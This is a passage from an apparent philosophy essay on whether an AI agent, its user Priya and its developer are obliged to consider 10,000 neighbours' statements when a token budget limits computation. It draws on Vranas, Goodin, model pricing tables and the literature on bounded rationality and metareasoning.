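Adams made himself unable to keep his promise, but it was Priya who made her agent unable to read all the statements, by giving it a small budget. For the agent, that budget is more like a car breaking down. On Vranas's view, the agent has no obligation to read all the statements, and it could not have read them earlier either. Priya, however, could have set a larger budget earlier.

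Sinnott-Armstrong's view supports a similar conclusion. Even if an obligation can survive inability, the agent never promised the neighbours anything and didn't choose its budget, so any surviving obligation is more plausibly Priya's. A version of the lunch experiment in which Adams's employer keeps him late would be a closer parallel to the agent's case, and could show whether people blame the employer, Adams or both.

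The agent would be in Adams's position if it had used up an adequate budget itself. Suppose Priya gives it 25 million tokens, and it uses 24 million to shorten the lorries' routes by two minutes. It then has too few left for the statements, although it had enough when it started.

Even with one million tokens, the agent has better options than ignoring the neighbours. With a tenth of its budget, it could read 50 statements chosen at random. It could also avoid closing every road out of a street at once, and tell Priya that it hasn't read most of the statements. Vranas's debtor, who cannot repay a loan on time, has to repay it as soon as possible afterwards. Similarly, the agent could change the Tuesday closure once the man complains. Some people doubt that software can have obligations. If they are right, the user and developer are responsible for making the agent behave this way.

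Priya's obligation depends on what she could foresee and what more computation would cost her. Vranas counts people as able to do something even when it would be unreasonable to expect it of them. On his view, Priya can buy more tokens if she has the money, even at a high price, so Premise 2 doesn't apply. The high price is a reason against buying them, which she has to weigh against the harm to her neighbours.

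The developer determines what an agent can do with a given budget. OpenAI lets customers set GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort to one of five levels, from "low" to "max", but OpenAI decides what each level does, and the model can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response. Developers also set prices and defaults, and decide whether a product warns its users when a budget is too small for the agent to consider other people. If Priya's software had limited the agent to a million tokens without telling her, she would be like the Adams whose car breaks down, and the developer would be more like the Adams who goes to the cinema.

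All three might have an excuse. The agent had a small budget, Priya accepted the default, and the developer expected customers to raise the limit if they needed to. If everyone accepts these excuses, nobody looks after the man who needs dialysis. In Goodin's hospital example, a patient who is on no doctor's list is the responsibility of all the staff. By the same reasoning, Priya and the developer should each do what they can for the neighbours without assuming that the other has done it.

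### An agent that can ask for more

Suppose the agent can message Priya to ask for another 20 million tokens. If it knows she would agree, it can get the statements read by asking, so it can't claim it was unable to if it doesn't ask. If it doesn't know what she would say, it can still ask, so premise 2 does not excuse it from asking. If she refuses, the agent still can't read all the statements, but Priya has now chosen the limit knowing what it means for her neighbours.

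Priya's firm might also be able to ask for higher usage limits. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, customers who need more than the highest standard limits can contact its sales team, so the firm can't treat even those limits as fixed until it has asked.

However, an agent with one second to book an appointment cannot wait for Priya to reply, so it would have to ask in advance. Frequent requests would also take up her attention, which may be scarcer than her money. She could give the agent standing permission to spend up to $200 whenever it expects the benefit to other people to be at least three times the cost. Without such permission, the agent should not charge the computation to her account, because being able to ask her for money does not entitle it to take any. Its estimate of the benefit could also be wrong.

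### The cost of considering 10,000 people

At $5 per million tokens, reading all 10,000 statements costs $100. Suppose reading them would lead to a schedule worth an average of 5 cents more to each neighbour, or $500 in total, after putting a money value on less noise and fewer missed appointments. Impartial optimization counts both this gain and Priya's $100 loss, so reading the statements has a net benefit of $400. If Priya can afford the $100, the limit does not justify leaving the statements unread.

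If the average gain were only 0.2 cents per person, reading all the statements would cost $100 and gain $20, leaving people $80 worse off overall. An impartial agent should then not read them all, even if it has the money. The break-even point is an average gain of 1 cent per person. These figures treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone, but a dollar probably does more good for a poor neighbour than for a construction firm.

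An agent that doesn't read every statement can still give weight to the neighbours' interests. For $5, it could read 500 statements. If this achieved half of the $20 gain, the neighbours would gain $10 for $5 of computation. Even without reading any statements, the agent could use what it already knows about typical residents, such as that most sleep at night.

Actual prices vary widely. The table uses the prices Anthropic listed in late November 2026, when its output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. It assumes that the model also writes a 200-token note about each person. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, in which answers may be delayed. The break-even column uses the batch price because work done on a six-month schedule can wait.

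| Model | Reading only | Reading and writing notes | Same work in a batch | Break-even gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $160 | $240 | $120 | 1.2 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $80 | $120 | $60 | 0.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $40 | $60 | $30 | 0.3 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2 | $3 | $1.50 | 0.015 cents |

The figures for Haiku are based on the agent sending the statements in groups of about forty, because longer requests cost more. OpenAI's prices cover a similar range to those of the three more expensive models. Reading the statements would cost $200 with GPT-6 Astra and $40 with GPT-6 Sol.

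With a possible gain of 0.2 cents per person, or $20 in total, only Haiku is worth using. It is a weaker model and might miss a lot, but it would cover its $1.50 cost by achieving just 7.5% of the possible gain. It could also read all the statements and pass the 100 most worrying ones to Fable, for a total of $2.70. If the screening worked, those 100 would include the statement from the man who needs dialysis. The price of the most expensive model therefore doesn't show that considering her neighbours would cost Priya too much.

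Prices also change. In October 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, so reading the statements with it would have cost $300. Opus 5.5 can read them for $80. If the neighbours' total gain were $200, reading the statements would be worth the cost only with the newer model. A firm that set its budget in 2025 should therefore reconsider it.

Priya can apply the same test to the computation her agent does for her benefit. Suppose the last $5 spent on it saves her firm $6, but would have brought the neighbours $25 if the agent had spent it on reading 500 statements. The agent has then favoured her at their expense, and a limited budget doesn't justify this, because the agent could have spent the same $5 on them.

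### What more money can change

Some limits respond to money much better than others.

| What limits the agent | What doubling the spending buys |
|---|---|
| The cost of reading separate statements | Twice as many statements |
| The speed at which Fable 5.2 writes | Up to 2.5 times the speed |
| An exact search in which each extra road closure doubles the work | One more road closure |
| Information that residents keep private | Nothing, unless they agree to share it |

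The speed figure refers to Anthropic's "fast mode", which costs double for Fable 5.2. It can produce a slow answer sooner, but it won't let an agent do 45 minutes of reasoning in one second.

Lower prices help with reading much more than with searching. If the price per token falls from $15 to $4, the same budget pays for reading 3.75 times as many statements. But an exact search doubles in length with every closure, so the same budget pays for fewer than two extra closures.

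Priya is therefore to blame for not paying for the statements, if they are worth reading, but not for failing to find the best possible schedule, which may be impossible on any realistic budget. But her agent doesn't have to use an exact search. It could start from a reasonable schedule and move one closure at a time whenever this helped the neighbours more than it cost the firm. A developer who gave the agent only the exact method, which then ran out of time, would have chosen the agent's limit too, even though the limit on exact search itself is mathematical.

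### Deciding how long to deliberate

The cost calculation assumed that Priya knew how much good it would do to read the statements. Usually she would have to find out, which also takes computation. Lipman (1991) opens *How to Decide How to Decide How to* with a remark about this problem from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage observed that someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

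In 1971, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a standard that includes the cost of thinking. His "type II rationality" means maximizing expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) sets out a modern version, in which the agent chooses the computation c with the highest value of

maxₐ E_c[u(a)] − cost(c).

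Here E_c[u(a)] is the expected utility of act a as estimated by computation c, and the agent takes the act with the highest estimate. *Selecting Computations* (2014) traces the idea of treating the choice of computations as a decision problem to a 1968 paper by Matheson. It also describes how Russell and Wefald used this approach to control a program's search in the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

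For example, suppose Priya's agent thinks that reading all the statements has a 20% chance of gaining $500 and an 80% chance of gaining only $20. Reading them all costs $100, so the expected net benefit is $16. But the agent could first read 200 statements for $2. Suppose this brings no gain by itself but shows which gain to expect. The agent would then read the rest only if the gain would be $500, and the expected net benefit would rise to $78.40.

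Why should the agent read 200 statements first instead of 50 or 1,000? It could investigate that too, but it would then have to decide how much computation to spend on the investigation. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that reasoning about the resources that reasoning uses leads to an infinite regress. Even the first step of this regress can be computationally hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows this for three such decisions, including how to divide thinking time among several problems and how to choose a limited number of tests to find out the state of the world. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, also doubted that Good's standard could be made precise without losing sight of why computation matters.

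Lipman's solution is to describe the agent's options more fully. In his example, an agent can take $100, or take a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could also try to find out whether the number is prime, or buy a book of methods for finding out. Each added option brings new uncertainty, and so new ways to reduce it. Lipman proves that if a theorist keeps adding these options, the list eventually stops growing, though possibly only after infinitely many steps. The list then includes every way of thinking further, and the agent chooses the option that seems best to it. The theorist builds the list, so the agent doesn't have to work through those steps.

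Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that these enormous lists bear little resemblance to the problems that limited agents face. He also rejects Jon Elster's proposal that an agent should at some point stop deliberating and settle for an act that is good enough. The agent would still have to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at its options, and it could deliberate about both.

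Thorstad's own solution is to treat each level as a separate question. How to act, how to deliberate about it, and how to choose a way of deliberating each have their own best answer. Limited agents probably face only the first few of these questions, and the best answer at a very high level may be to do nothing. Thorstad gives the example of an overworked mother who borrows too much because she has sensibly given her attention to more urgent problems. He thinks her family can still blame her for the loan when they lose their home. Similarly, Priya's agent could be right to stop reading after 200 statements and still be wrong to choose the Tuesday closure.

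In *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), Holly Smith asked whether there is a regress problem. Her later two-tier theory suggests one way an agent could avoid the regress, which is for someone else to rank the decision guides beforehand.

Designers can do something similar with software. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes deliberation as repeated choices between performing another computation and stopping to act. If a developer trains an agent to make these choices well, the agent can stop without first calculating how long to think about stopping. The developer still has to decide how much training to do, but the same training can serve millions of later decisions.

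Such training makes the developer responsible for another limit, because the agent will learn to stop thinking when further thought no longer improves what the developer rewards.
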